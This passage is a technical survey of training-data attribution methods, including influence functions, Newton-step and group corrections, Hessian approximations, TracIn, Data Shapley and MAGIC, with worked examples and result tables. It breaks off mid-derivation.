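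Their new theorem needs conditions only near the endpoint of the Newton step. The loss on the remaining examples still has a slight slope there, because the Hessian changed along the way. Suppose this slope is at most s, and the loss has a curvature of at least c everywhere within a distance r of the endpoint. If s/c is less than r, the loss must have a minimum within s/c of the endpoint, because anywhere further out in that region it rises outwards. If the loss is convex everywhere, this minimum is the retrained model. Otherwise the theorem guarantees only a nearby local minimum, and retraining may end up in a different one.

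Rubinstein and Hopkins apply the theorem to logistic regression with normally distributed features to see how the errors depend on n, d and the number of removed examples, k. They assume k and d are both much smaller than √n. The table gives the size of the errors in the parameters, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Distance | k random examples | Worst choice of k examples |
|---|---|---|
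| Newton step to retrained model | kd/n² | (kd + k²)/n² |
| Influence function to Newton step | (k + d)√(kd)/n² | (k² + d√(kd))/n² |

When the second distance is much larger than the first, it approximately equals the influence function's error. This happens whenever the model has many more parameters (d) than there are examples to remove (k). With 100 times as many parameters as removed examples, the influence function's error is roughly ten times the Newton step's. If k is much larger than d, the Newton step is still clearly better for random sets, but the rates no longer distinguish the two methods for the worst sets.

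The rates for random sets are easier to interpret as fractions of the effect. Removing k random examples moves the parameters by about √(kd)/n, so the relative error is about (k + d)/n for the influence function and √(kd)/n for the Newton step. In the influence function's error, d/n is the average leverage and k/n is the share of the data removed. Rescaling each example by 1/(1 − h) corrects for the leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for the k/n term by multiplying the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k), which makes it as accurate as the Newton step for random sets. This second factor is meant for large datasets. With the five numbers, it overshoots, turning −1.5 into −2.5, because it partly repeats the first correction.

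The theorem covers only cases where the influence function is already accurate, which is a serious limitation. With a million examples, k and d must be well below 1,000, so the relative error is at most around 0.2%. The real datasets in the 2025 experiments are far outside this range, and one has more features than examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random sets also hold when k and d are a modest fraction of n. They have some evidence from an artificial dataset with 65,536 examples and 512 features (twice √n) and from the film reviews. In both, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were substantially more accurate than the other two methods, especially for large removals.

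A separate theorem in the 2025 paper bounds the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step. The gap is small if the removed examples affect the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, unlike the two fives. An informal calculation for linear regression gives a relative gap of at most about k√d/n. When 5% of the examples are removed and there are 2,048 features, this bound is about 2.3, which is too large to ensure that the rescaled estimate is close to the Newton step. The accuracy of the rescaled estimates on the larger removals therefore still lacks a full explanation.

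### The cost of one query and of many

If a model is small enough for its Hessian to fit in memory, building H takes about nd² operations and inverting it takes about d³. The influence function requires both steps only once. The table gives approximate operation counts for linear or logistic regression, where a query asks how removing one set of k examples changes one output. The additive methods first calculate a score for every example, which takes about nd further operations for each output.

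| Method | Preparation | Each query |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | nd² + d³ | k additions |
| Rescaled influence function | nd² + d³, plus nd² for the leverages | k additions |
| Newton step | nd² | kd² + d³ |
| Retraining | None | One training run |

For a single query, the three estimates take about the same amount of computation, so the Newton step is the best choice. For thousands of queries, the additive methods are much faster. Predicting the effect of removing 480 examples from the cat-or-dog model takes 480 additions with either additive method, while a new Newton step takes on the order of 2,048³, or about nine billion, operations. Additive scores also let us find the set of k examples with the largest predicted effect by picking the k highest scores.

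Huang and colleagues give a higher operation count for the rescaled scores in linear regression, about d³ per example. But once H⁻¹ is available, computing each leverage takes only one multiplication by it, about d² operations. Rubinstein and Hopkins found the extra running time negligible in all their experiments.

This advantage disappears when the Hessian is too large to store. Koh and Liang avoid building it by solving for H⁻¹∇f with repeated Hessian-vector products. One solution is enough to score every training example for the output f, because each score is the dot product of that solution with the example's gradient. But each leverage involves H⁻¹ multiplied by a different example's features, so exact rescaling would require a separate solution for every training example.

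## Estimating the effect of removing a group of training examples

The influence function and its rescaled version both estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' individual scores. This sum leaves out interactions between examples, so it can count near-duplicates twice, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out.

### Why the effects of similar examples don't add up

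In the list 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, removing one five lowers the mean from 2 to 1.25, a change of −0.75. Removing both lowers it by 2, which is more than twice as much, because no other five is left to raise the mean. Adding one five raises the mean by 0.5, but adding two raises it by only 0.86, which is less than twice as much. Summing individual effects therefore tends to underestimate the effect of removing near-duplicates and overestimate the effect of adding them.

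*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that in linear regression, removing c copies of an example has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one, where h is the leverage of each copy. For the two fives, h is 0.2 and the ratio is 2.67. The ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1, so examples that look unimportant individually can matter a great deal together. Removing two examples can also have a smaller effect than removing just one of them, even when each has a large effect in the same direction on its own. Choosing a group by its members' individual scores can therefore give the wrong group, even when those scores are exact.

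For a single regression coefficient, the exact effect has a simple form. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, write the drop in the coefficient as

Σ wᵢ (removed examples) ÷ Σ cⱼ (remaining examples)

Here wᵢ is an example's feature value times its residual, and cⱼ is a squared feature value. The mean is a regression on a feature that always equals 1, so removing the fives changes the mean by (3 + 3) ÷ (5 − 2) = 2. Each removed example adds a separate term to the numerator, but it also shrinks the denominator, which increases the contributions of the other removed examples.

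This formula can be used to find the most influential group without trying every combination. Checking every group of 10 from 100 examples would take about 200 days at a microsecond each. Konrad and Kuschnig instead start with a guess η for the largest effect, pick the k examples with the highest wᵢ + ηcᵢ, and use that group's exact effect as the next η. They prove that repeating these steps finds the most influential group of size k for one coefficient, with any adjustment for other variables held fixed. Removing the most influential remaining example at each step can fail, because an early choice may not belong to that group.

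### Correcting the parameter shift

Removing a group of training examples changes the trained parameters, which in turn changes a target such as the loss on a test example. The influence function approximates the parameters as a linear function of the group's weight in the training loss, and the target as a linear function of the parameters, so there are two errors to correct.

We can start with the shift. Let T be the removed group, H_T the sum of its members' Hessians, and u = H⁻¹Σgᵢ the first-order shift. Suppose the group's weight falls from 1 to 1 − t. For a quadratic loss, the Hessian of the weighted loss is then H − tH_T, and the shift is

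t(H − tH_T)⁻¹ Σgᵢ = tu + t²H⁻¹H_T u + …

At t = 1, the second-order estimate of the shift is u + H⁻¹H_T u. For the five numbers, u is −1.2 and this estimate is −1.68, as calculated earlier. The exact shift is −2.

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, use a slightly different path. As the group's weight falls, the weights of the remaining examples rise so that the total stays constant. Both paths end at the same model, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not move the minimum. If the group makes up a share p of the data, then the gradient of the reweighted loss at the original parameters is −tΣgᵢ/(1 − p), and its Hessian is H + t(pH − H_T)/(1 − p). Expanding as before gives

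u/(1 − p) + (H⁻¹H_T − pI)u/(1 − p)²

where I is the identity matrix. Like the plain version, this leaves out third derivatives of the loss, which Basu and colleagues assume are small. Their main theorem shows the signs for increasing the group's weight. For a removal, the first-order term changes sign and the second-order term does not, as in the formula above.

For the five numbers, p is 0.4, so the first term is already −2 and the second is zero. This path is exact for a quadratic loss when the group's share of the curvature equals its share of the examples. If its share of the curvature is much smaller than its share of the examples, the plain path is more accurate.

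Basu and colleagues tested the correction by retraining logistic regression models, mainly looking at the prediction for one misclassified test example. On handwritten digits, when they removed random groups making up more than 36% of the training data, the corrected estimate's correlation with the retraining results was almost always at least 40% higher than the first-order estimate's. The improvement was slight for small random groups, but at least 15% for groups of every size drawn from a single class. On a neural network with two hidden layers, neither estimate correlated significantly with the retraining results.

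The correction requires solving a second linear system in H, and Basu and colleagues report an average running time of 28.2 seconds with the correction and 16.7 seconds without it. A Newton step requires solving only one system, so it is usually the better choice for a single group in a convex model.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, propose a variant of the Newton step that takes less computation. A group's predicted effect may be near zero because every member has a weak effect or because strong effects cancel. They sort the members into clusters, calculate a first-order parameter shift for each cluster, and choose how far to move in the direction of each shift, accounting for the curvature lost when the group is removed. If these few directions spanned the whole parameter space, the result would be a full Newton step, apart from their approximation to the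 Hessian. Their estimates were more accurate than plain sums, but they measured accuracy against the minimum of an objective that keeps the new model close to the old one, not against retraining.

### Correcting the target

The second straight line is the target's dependence on the parameters. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct this one and leave the shift at first order. Let f be the target and Q its Hessian at the trained parameters. A second-order expansion gives

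change in f ≈ ∇f · u + ½ uᵀQu

The shift u is the sum of the members' separate shifts, uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ, so the curvature term splits into pairs:

½ uᵀQu = ½ Σᵢ uᵢᵀQuᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ uᵢᵀQuⱼ

Only the second sum describes interactions, because the first would be there even if the examples were unrelated. If the target is ½θ², then Q = 1. Each five has a shift of −0.6, so the two self terms are 0.18 each and the pair term is 0.36, for a total of 0.72.

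In logistic regression with two classes, the sign of a pair term has a simple interpretation. An example with features xᵢ, label yᵢ (0 or 1) and predicted probability pᵢ has the gradient (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, so the pair term is

(pᵢ − yᵢ)(pⱼ − yⱼ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹QH⁻¹xⱼ

If the two examples have very similar features and the target is convex, the last factor is positive, so the sign depends on the labels. Suppose the model gives both examples a probability of 0.6. If both labels are 1, the first two factors are both −0.4, and their product is 0.16. If one label is 1 and the other is 0, the factors are −0.4 and 0.6, and their product is −0.24.

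A positive pair term raises the predicted loss. When we add examples instead of removing them, the first-order term changes sign but the curvature term does not. Adding two similar examples of the same class therefore helps less than their separate scores suggest, because they provide overlapping evidence. Adding two similar examples from different classes helps more, because together they help locate the boundary between the classes. Heo and colleagues extend the argument to networks with many classes, under further assumptions about the predictions. In their experiments on images, the average pair term was lowest for similar-looking images from different classes and highest for images within a class.

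The pair term does not capture every kind of redundancy. Hu and colleagues used a target that is linear in the parameters, so Q and every pair term are zero, and the parameter shift alone makes sums underestimate the effect of removing similar examples. Heo and colleagues, however, cite this work when they say that the pair term explains the underestimate.

### When one error hides the other

The five numbers show how the two corrections combine. The target ½θ² is the squared-error loss on a test value of 0. Removing both fives takes θ from 2 to 0, so the loss falls by exactly 2. The table also includes a test value of 5, where the same removal raises the loss ½(θ − 5)² by exactly 8.

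| Parameter shift | Test value 0, linear target | Test value 0, with curvature | Test value 5, linear target | Test value 5, with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order, −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.68 | 3.6 | 4.32 |
| Second order, −1.68 | −3.36 | −1.95 | 5.04 | 6.45 |
| Exact, −2 | −4 | −2 | 6 | 8 |

For the test value of 0, the plain influence function is off by 0.4. Correcting only the target reduces the error slightly, to 0.32. Correcting only the shift raises it to 1.36, and using the exact shift with a linear target raises it to 2. The original estimate was fairly good only because it underestimated the shift, which compensated for using a slope that was too steep for the rest of the shift. With both second-order corrections, the error is 0.05.

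For the test value of 5, every correction helps. The difference depends on whether removing the group lowers or raises the loss. A convex loss lies above its tangent, so a linear approximation of it always makes the estimated change too low. If the estimated shift is too short, the estimated change is too high when the loss falls and too low when it rises. The two errors partly cancel when the loss falls and add up when it rises. Removing harmful training data lowers the loss, so a better estimate of the shift can make the final estimate worse for someone looking for such data.

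When there are only a few groups to test, we can easily avoid the target error by adding the estimated shift to the parameters and running the model, as *Newfluence* does for single examples. This includes the target's curvature at every order and takes one forward pass per test example. The pair terms are more useful for comparing many possible groups.

### Tests against retraining

Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small network on handwritten digits, the same kind of network on images of clothing and on two tables of measurements, and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs. They deliberately chose groups that are hard for additive scores. Each group consisted of a random training example and the 399 others with the most similar model outputs, except in one small dataset, where groups had 100 members.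 For each of 50 groups per dataset, they retrained from scratch without that group and measured the change in average test loss.

The Spearman correlation between first-order influence and the exact effects was high on the digits but near zero in the hardest cases. Koh and colleagues had found much more consistent rankings, but only in convex models. Adding the target's curvature gave the highest correlation in all six cases and raised it by up to 0.67. With 50 groups, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.1 or 0.2, so the largest improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

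Part of the improvement probably comes from using the average test loss as the target. Training brings the gradient of the average training loss close to zero, and the average test loss often has a similar shape, so its gradient is small too and the first-order estimate carries little information. If the target were the training loss, the first-order estimate at the minimum would be zero for every group, and the curvature term would be the whole estimate. The correction may help less when the target is the loss on one test example, where the gradient is usually larger.

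The shift correction from Basu and colleagues was unstable in the same tests. Heo and colleagues argue that a neural network's parameters need not change smoothly as the training examples' weights change, so a second-order expansion along that path is unreliable. But the test loss is a smooth function of the parameters. Offsetting errors could also partly explain why correcting only the shift sometimes did harm, but not fully, because adding the shift correction to the target correction either made almost no difference or substantially lowered the correlation.

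In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead extend the series for the shift to higher orders and keep the target linear, arguing that the shift usually captures the main second-order effects. Heo and colleagues' results count against this assumption, at least for average test loss and groups of similar examples.

The series only motivates their actual method, AirRep, which learns to predict group effects from thousands of fine-tuning runs on random subsets. It turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, scores every training example against the test example, and gives more weight to those with larger scores. On four instruction datasets, its average linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well it ranks random subsets by their effect, was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient-based method. Without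 the weighting, the LDS was 0.20. But the weighting doesn't account for redundancy. The prediction depends only on the individual scores, so two near-duplicates get the same result as two unrelated examples with the same scores.

### Selecting training data for Llama-3.1-8B

Redundancy is a serious problem when people use attribution to select training data. In a small test, Heo and colleagues chose subsets from 5,000 images of digits or clothing and trained a network on each. The subsets with the highest first-order scores came from only a few classes when they were small, and produced worse models than random subsets did. Subsets chosen with the pair terms included were about as varied as random ones and produced better models than those chosen by any other method tested.

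They then applied the method to about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples, which pair a request with a good response, and selected 5% of them for each of seven tasks. The procedure was:

1. Fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on 13,534 random examples, to get a model at which to calculate gradients.
2. Compute a compressed version of uᵢ for every candidate, and multiply it by the Hessian Q of the loss on the target task.
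3. Add the candidate with the lowest value of −∇f · uᵢ + uᵀQuᵢ + ½ uᵢᵀQuᵢ, where u is the sum of the shifts for the candidates already chosen. The middle term penalises a candidate that resembles them.
4. Repeat until there are 13,534 examples, then fine-tune the original Llama model on these alone.

The table compares this method with random selection, the same scores without pair terms, and three other methods. LESS ranks candidates by how closely their gradients match those of the target task, RDS+ by the model's internal activations, and NV-Embed by text embeddings. Accuracy is averaged over five runs, and the computation includes the first fine-tuning run for methods that need one.

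| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA | SQuAD | Average of seven tasks | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 75.76 | 63.00 | – |
| Additive influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 76.92 | 57.31 | 31 |
| LESS | 41.83 | 8.82 | 76.73 | 61.17 | 315 |
| RDS+ | 58.44 | 24.65 | 57.60 | 61.09 | 23 |
| NV-Embed | 57.97 | 8.43 | 76.52 | 61.82 | 109 |
| With pair terms | 52.69 | 30.94 | 79.87 | 66.85 | 31 |

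Selection with pair terms beat random selection on all seven tasks and had the best result on five. Additive influence did worse than random selection on six. Its very low score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accounts for about half of the 9.5-point gap between the two influence methods' average scores. However, the pair terms also improved the result on every other task.

GSM8K is also the main exception to the method's success, as RDS+ and NV-Embed both beat it there by more than five points. Heo and colleagues suggest that the problems in GSM8K are so alike that retrieving near-identical examples works well. The other exception is ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, where the best method beat theirs by only 0.6 points.

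These results show that the pair terms are useful for choosing data, but not whether the estimated effects are the right size. The formula estimates the effect of adding the chosen examples to the 13,534 random ones, while the final model is trained on the chosen examples alone. Adding them would also double the data, which is a large change for a second-order estimate.

The full selection step adds only 0.07 GPU-hours per task, or about four minutes, of which the greedy loop takes about 50 seconds. By comparison, both influence methods use 9.2 GPU-hours for the first fine-tuning run and 22 to compute gradients for the candidates. The added computation is small because the curvature calculations use the compressed gradients, not the model's full set of parameters.

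Heo and colleagues ran the experiment on eight GPUs with 48 GB of memory each but do not report total memory use. Their algorithm stores two compressed vectors per candidate, uᵢ and Quᵢ, and a number for its self term. Additive selection can reduce each candidate to one score per task. The vectors Quᵢ depend on the target, so a new task requires recomputing them but not the vectors uᵢ.

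## Tracing training data in neural networks: a better Hessian, or the path of training

The influence function assumes that the Hessian is invertible and that training has reached a minimum. Neural networks usually break both assumptions. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. A large network also has many sets of parameters that fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions. In other directions the curvature can be negative, and multiplying by the inverse Hessian then moves the parameters the wrong way.

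### Damping the Hessian

The usual remedy is damping, which replaces the Hessian H with H + λI, adding a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) uses damping because negative curvature makes its step-by-step calculation of the inverse unstable, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses it because near-zero curvature leaves the Hessian with no inverse.

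Suppose removing an example leaves a gradient of 1 in each of two directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0.01. Without damping, the estimated shifts are 0.1 and 100. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.099 and 9.1, so damping barely affects the high-curvature direction but cuts the shift in the flat one by a factor of eleven.

Damping also changes what the formula estimates. H + λI is the Hessian of the training loss plus a penalty, ½λ‖θ − θ̂‖², for moving away from the trained parameters θ̂. The damped estimate therefore describes retraining that stays close to the original model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that such fixes move the estimate away from the effect of retraining without the example.

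Stopping training early has a similar effect to damping. In the example, 100 steps of gradient descent from θ̂ at a learning rate of 0.1 would move the parameters by 9.5 in the flat direction, close to the damped estimate of 9.1. In general, T steps at a learning rate of η act roughly like damping of 1/(ηT). Damping is therefore reasonable for predicting the effect of a short round of further training, but retraining from a new random start may lead to a very different model.

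*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids inverting the Hessian by measuring how the training example's loss and the model's output vary together across parameter settings near θ̂. If the loss is approximately quadratic there, the leading term of this measure is the damped influence function. The full measure also includes higher-order effects.

### From the identity matrix to the full Hessian

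A large network's Hessian is hard to store even with damping, so most methods replace it with something simpler. These methods start from two sources of curvature in the training loss. The loss is a curved function of the network's outputs, and the outputs are curved functions of the parameters. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the first kind of curvature and drops the second. It has no negative curvature for the usual losses, and it is close to the Hessian when the network fits its training data well.

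Further simplifications lead down to the identity matrix:

- **Block Gauss–Newton** treats each layer separately, ignoring how changes in one layer alter the gradients in another.
- **K-FAC** (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) builds each layer's matrix from two smaller ones, for the layer's inputs and for the gradients at its outputs, as if the two were independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million.
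- **EK-FAC** keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients, so it is more accurate than K-FAC.
- **The identity matrix** ignores curvature altogether. The influence score is then just the dot product of the training gradient and the test gradient.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested whether approximating the Hessian more accurately gives more accurate influence scores. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and, for each setting, retrained about 5,000 times, using 50 random seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data. More accurate matrices generally gave higher linear datamodeling scores (LDS). The full Hessian was best or level with Gauss–Newton, followed by block Gauss–Newton, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

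The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total drop in LDS from the full Hessian to K-FAC, for a network of depth 8 and width 16. A negative figure means the LDS rose slightly.

| Simplification | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Gauss–Newton to separate layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
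| Separate layers to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which drops the curvature of the outputs, caused 72% of the fall in the scores' accuracy (LDS) but only 3.5% of the error in the matrix. Hong and colleagues conclude that the two Kronecker steps were the main source of degradation, which is true of the matrix error but not of LDS at 10 epochs. The differences between methods also shrank as training went on, so a better Hessian helped least when the network had nearly converged.

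These results may not carry over to large models. The networks were tiny, and Hong and colleagues used no damping, because damping would have made the comparison unfair. They instead discarded directions with curvature very close to zero. With heavy damping, the choice of matrix may matter less.

### When gradient similarity is good enough

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three methods on language models trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself", and trained a second model on the rest. They took test sentences that only the model trained on all the data got right and checked whether the ten training sentences each method scored highest had the property.

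Gradient similarity, which uses the identity matrix, was consistently the weakest method. K-FAC was best on all four grammatical properties. For facts, the best method was TrackStar, which estimates curvature from how compressed gradients vary across the training and test examples. The success rate was 86% for sentences with "there is" or "there are", but only 30% for reflexives and 35% for facts. BM25, a standard word-matching search, found reflexives every time. Sindlinger and colleagues also found no clear benefit from upgrading K-FAC to EK-FAC, although Hong and colleagues had found one.

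This test measures relevance, which differs from the effect of removing a training example. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct, so a method that gives it a high score may be right.

Gradient similarity does better in other settings. Sindlinger and colleagues cite fine-tuning experiments by Jaburi and colleagues in which the identity matrix often did as well as EK-FAC. Gradient similarity also needs the least computation, because K-FAC needs an extra pass over the training data to estimate curvature, and EK-FAC needs a second. All these methods need a gradient for every training example, and *LoRIF* (2026) identifies storing or recomputing these gradients as a separate bottleneck. For a million examples and a billion parameters, the gradients would take up two million gigabytes at 16 bits per number,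 so researchers usually compress them.

### Adding up the steps of training

A different approach is to use the gradients from training itself. Suppose that a step with learning rate ηₜ uses example i, whose gradient is ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ). The example moves the parameters by −ηₜ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), so to first order it lowers the test loss f by ηₜ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ) · ∇f(θₜ). TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds this up over the steps that used the example:

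score for i = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ) · ∇f(θₜ)

In practice, TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints instead of every training step. With only the final checkpoint and a constant learning rate, it ranks examples by the same dot product as gradient similarity. TracIn doesn't require training to reach a minimum or use an inverse Hessian, but its linear estimate of the change in loss can be wrong if the loss curves within a step.

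Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, corrected that error while studying a related question, which parameters are responsible for the fall in the training loss. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies each parameter's movement by its average gradient along the step:

L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = ∫ ∇L(θ) · dθ

This is the same kind of path integral as integrated gradients (IG), but it follows the path the parameters took during training. They estimated the average gradient over each step from the gradients at its start, middle and end, weighted 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. Adding the middle gradient doubles the computation. They subdivided steps until the scores summed to within 1% of the total change in loss. The method was practical only for small and medium networks, because each gradient is computed over the entire training set. On a typical step in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, only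 about 51% of the parameters moved in a direction that lowered the loss.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, made a similar correction for training examples. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, divides each step's change in test loss among the examples in the batch using Shapley values. The first-order version is identical to TracIn with every step included. The second-order version gives example i this share of the change:

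−η ∇ℓᵢ · ∇f + ½ η² ∇ℓᵢᵀ H_f Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ

H_f is the Hessian of the test loss, and the sum covers the whole batch. If the test loss is quadratic, this expression is exactly what IG would give for the step when all the examples' contributions grow together. The second term reduces the credit for near-duplicates in the same batch.

Computing a separate gradient for every example would make training far slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the structure of a linear layer, where an example's gradient is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For ordinary vector inputs, the dot product of two such gradients is the product of two much smaller dot products between values that training already computes, so the first-order version takes almost no extra time. The second-order version requires one more backpropagation per step, which roughly doubles the training time.

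Adding the second-order term did little to improve how well the method found or filtered training texts. On GPT-2, it reduced the error in estimating each step's change in loss from under 10% to under 4%. But when Wang and colleagues searched about 320,000 training texts for the source of a rewritten passage, the average rank of the right text improved only from 32.3 to 32.0. For texts that shared only a topic, it improved from 145.6 to 141.6. With either version, removing texts with negative scores and retraining cut the number of steps needed to reach a given test loss by about 25%.

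The steps are small, so there is little curvature within each one. TracIn's larger omission is that removing an example would also change every later step. In the earlier example, gradient descent fits a mean to 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5, starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. If the output is θ itself, TracIn's straight-line estimate is exact at every step. It attributes to each five a rise in θ of 3.4 after 10 steps and 30.4 after 100, but retraining without one five lowers the final θ by only 0.76 and 0.75, respectively. The scores keep growing because, near the mean, the fives continue to raise θ while the zeros lower it again. The scores for all five numbers still add up to the change in θ, so completeness doesn't reveal the problem.

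### Attribution for Adam

The formulas above also assume ordinary gradient descent. Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the past size and direction of its gradients, so an example's contribution is not simply proportional to its gradient. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a first-order version that includes this scaling. Its scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effects of single Adam steps. The paper reports correlations between 0.11 and 0.84 for the ordinary formula, depending on the test, so the size of the improvement is unclear. With the new method, training ran at 95% of its normal speed.

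They also removed the lowest-scoring 10% of examples from a sentiment dataset and retrained. The new model's accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 87.0% after random removal, a difference of about 15 of the 872 test examples. This is mild evidence that the scores are useful for choosing data. The near-perfect correlation applies only to single steps, so it doesn't show that the scores predict the effect of leaving an example out of the whole run.

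### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead calculate how the final output responds to an example's weight, including all the later changes in training. Let aₜ be the rate at which the final output changes with the parameters at step t. For ordinary gradient descent, the calculation runs backwards:

1. At the end of training, a_T is the gradient of the output, ∇f(θ_T).
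2. At each earlier step, aₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ)aₜ₊₁, where Hₜ is the Hessian of that step's training loss. This takes a Hessian-vector product.
3. The derivative of the output with respect to example i's weight is −Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ) · aₜ₊₁, over the steps that used the example.

TracIn uses ∇f(θₜ) in place of aₜ₊₁, so it ignores how later training alters a change in the parameters. In the five-number example, each later step halves the effect of an earlier one, so the derivative for a five is 0.60 after both 10 and 100 steps. The exact effect is about 0.75, while TracIn gives 3.4 and 30.4. The remaining error in the derivative comes from curvature in the example's weight.

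MAGIC is therefore still a first-order estimate, even though it uses Hessians throughout. It is an influence function with an exactly computed derivative. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random seed, and compared the losses on test examples with MAGIC's predictions.

| Model and training | LDS with 1% removed | Best earlier method |
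|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | 0.97 | No better than chance |

MAGIC also predicted the losses accurately, while the scores from TRAK and EK-FAC were far from the right size. MAGIC's LDS fell as more data was removed, up to 20%, which Ilyas and Engstrom attribute to curvature in the weights. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured a similar fall on CIFAR-10, from 0.91 with 1% removed to 0.78 with 5%. For a language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 at both fractions.

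For small random removals, getting the first derivative right seems to matter much more than adding a second-order term. But random subsets are an easy case for additive scores, because they contain few groups of similar examples. Heo and colleagues tested such groups and found large gains from including the target's curvature, though they started from an approximate first derivative. These experiments do not show how much MAGIC would gain from the same correction.

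Part of MAGIC's advantage may also come from how it was tested. MAGIC predicts how one particular model would change if it were retrained on altered data with the same starting parameters and data order. TRAK and EK-FAC aim to predict an average over random training runs. Estimating that average with MAGIC would require repeating the calculation for several seeds.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, so that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.

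### The cost of each query

Attributing one test example with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, this took about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single test example. However, MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of test examples, while theirs hardly grows.

One hundred test examples would therefore take as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs. With the same computation, we could retrain the model 300 to 500 times, leaving out a different group of training examples each time, and measure the exact effect of each removal on every test example. MAGIC is the better choice when there are few outputs and many possible removals. *GUILD* (2026), for example, uses it to find how each training demonstration affects a single measure, a robot's success on a target task.

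MAGIC can also attribute a weighted sum of many outputs in one backward calculation, called a replay, so attributing the average loss on a test set takes no more replays than attributing the loss on one example. Chen and colleagues' method, SPELL, uses this to estimate separate scores for many test examples. It chooses informative mixtures of the examples, runs a replay for each mixture, and estimates every example's scores from the results. Each replay also needs an extra forward calculation through training. The table shows the average LDS for 500 test examples with 1% of the training data removed.

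| Dataset | Replays | Single test examples | Random mixtures | SPELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Children's stories | 50 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Children's stories | 100 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

SPELL beats the alternatives but is much less accurate than MAGIC. With all 500 replays, the LDS is 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.99 on the stories. For someone who needs reliable scores for only 50 examples, running MAGIC on those 50 is a better choice.

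Whether Chen and colleagues' other method, MAGE, is more accurate than SPELL depends on the measure. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, MAGE's overall error was 16% of the size of the full table of scores, compared with 78% for SPELL. But its LDS was 0.34, lower than SPELL's 0.45. The overall error mostly reflects test examples with large scores, while the LDS counts every test example equally.

### A path through the labels

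*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) proposes the closest counterpart of IG for training data. The method gradually changes the label of each example i from a baseline ȳᵢ to its actual value yᵢ, instead of removing examples. At a fraction t of the way along this path, the label is ȳᵢ + t(yᵢ − ȳᵢ), and θ(t) is the model trained on all the labels at that point.

As in the derivation of the influence function, we can differentiate the condition for a minimum, this time along the path:

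H(t) dθ/dt + Σᵢ Jᵢ(t)(yᵢ − ȳᵢ) = 0

Here Jᵢ is the rate at which example i's gradient changes with its label. Solving for dθ/dt and multiplying by the gradient of the test loss gives one term for each example. Integrating that term gives the example's score:

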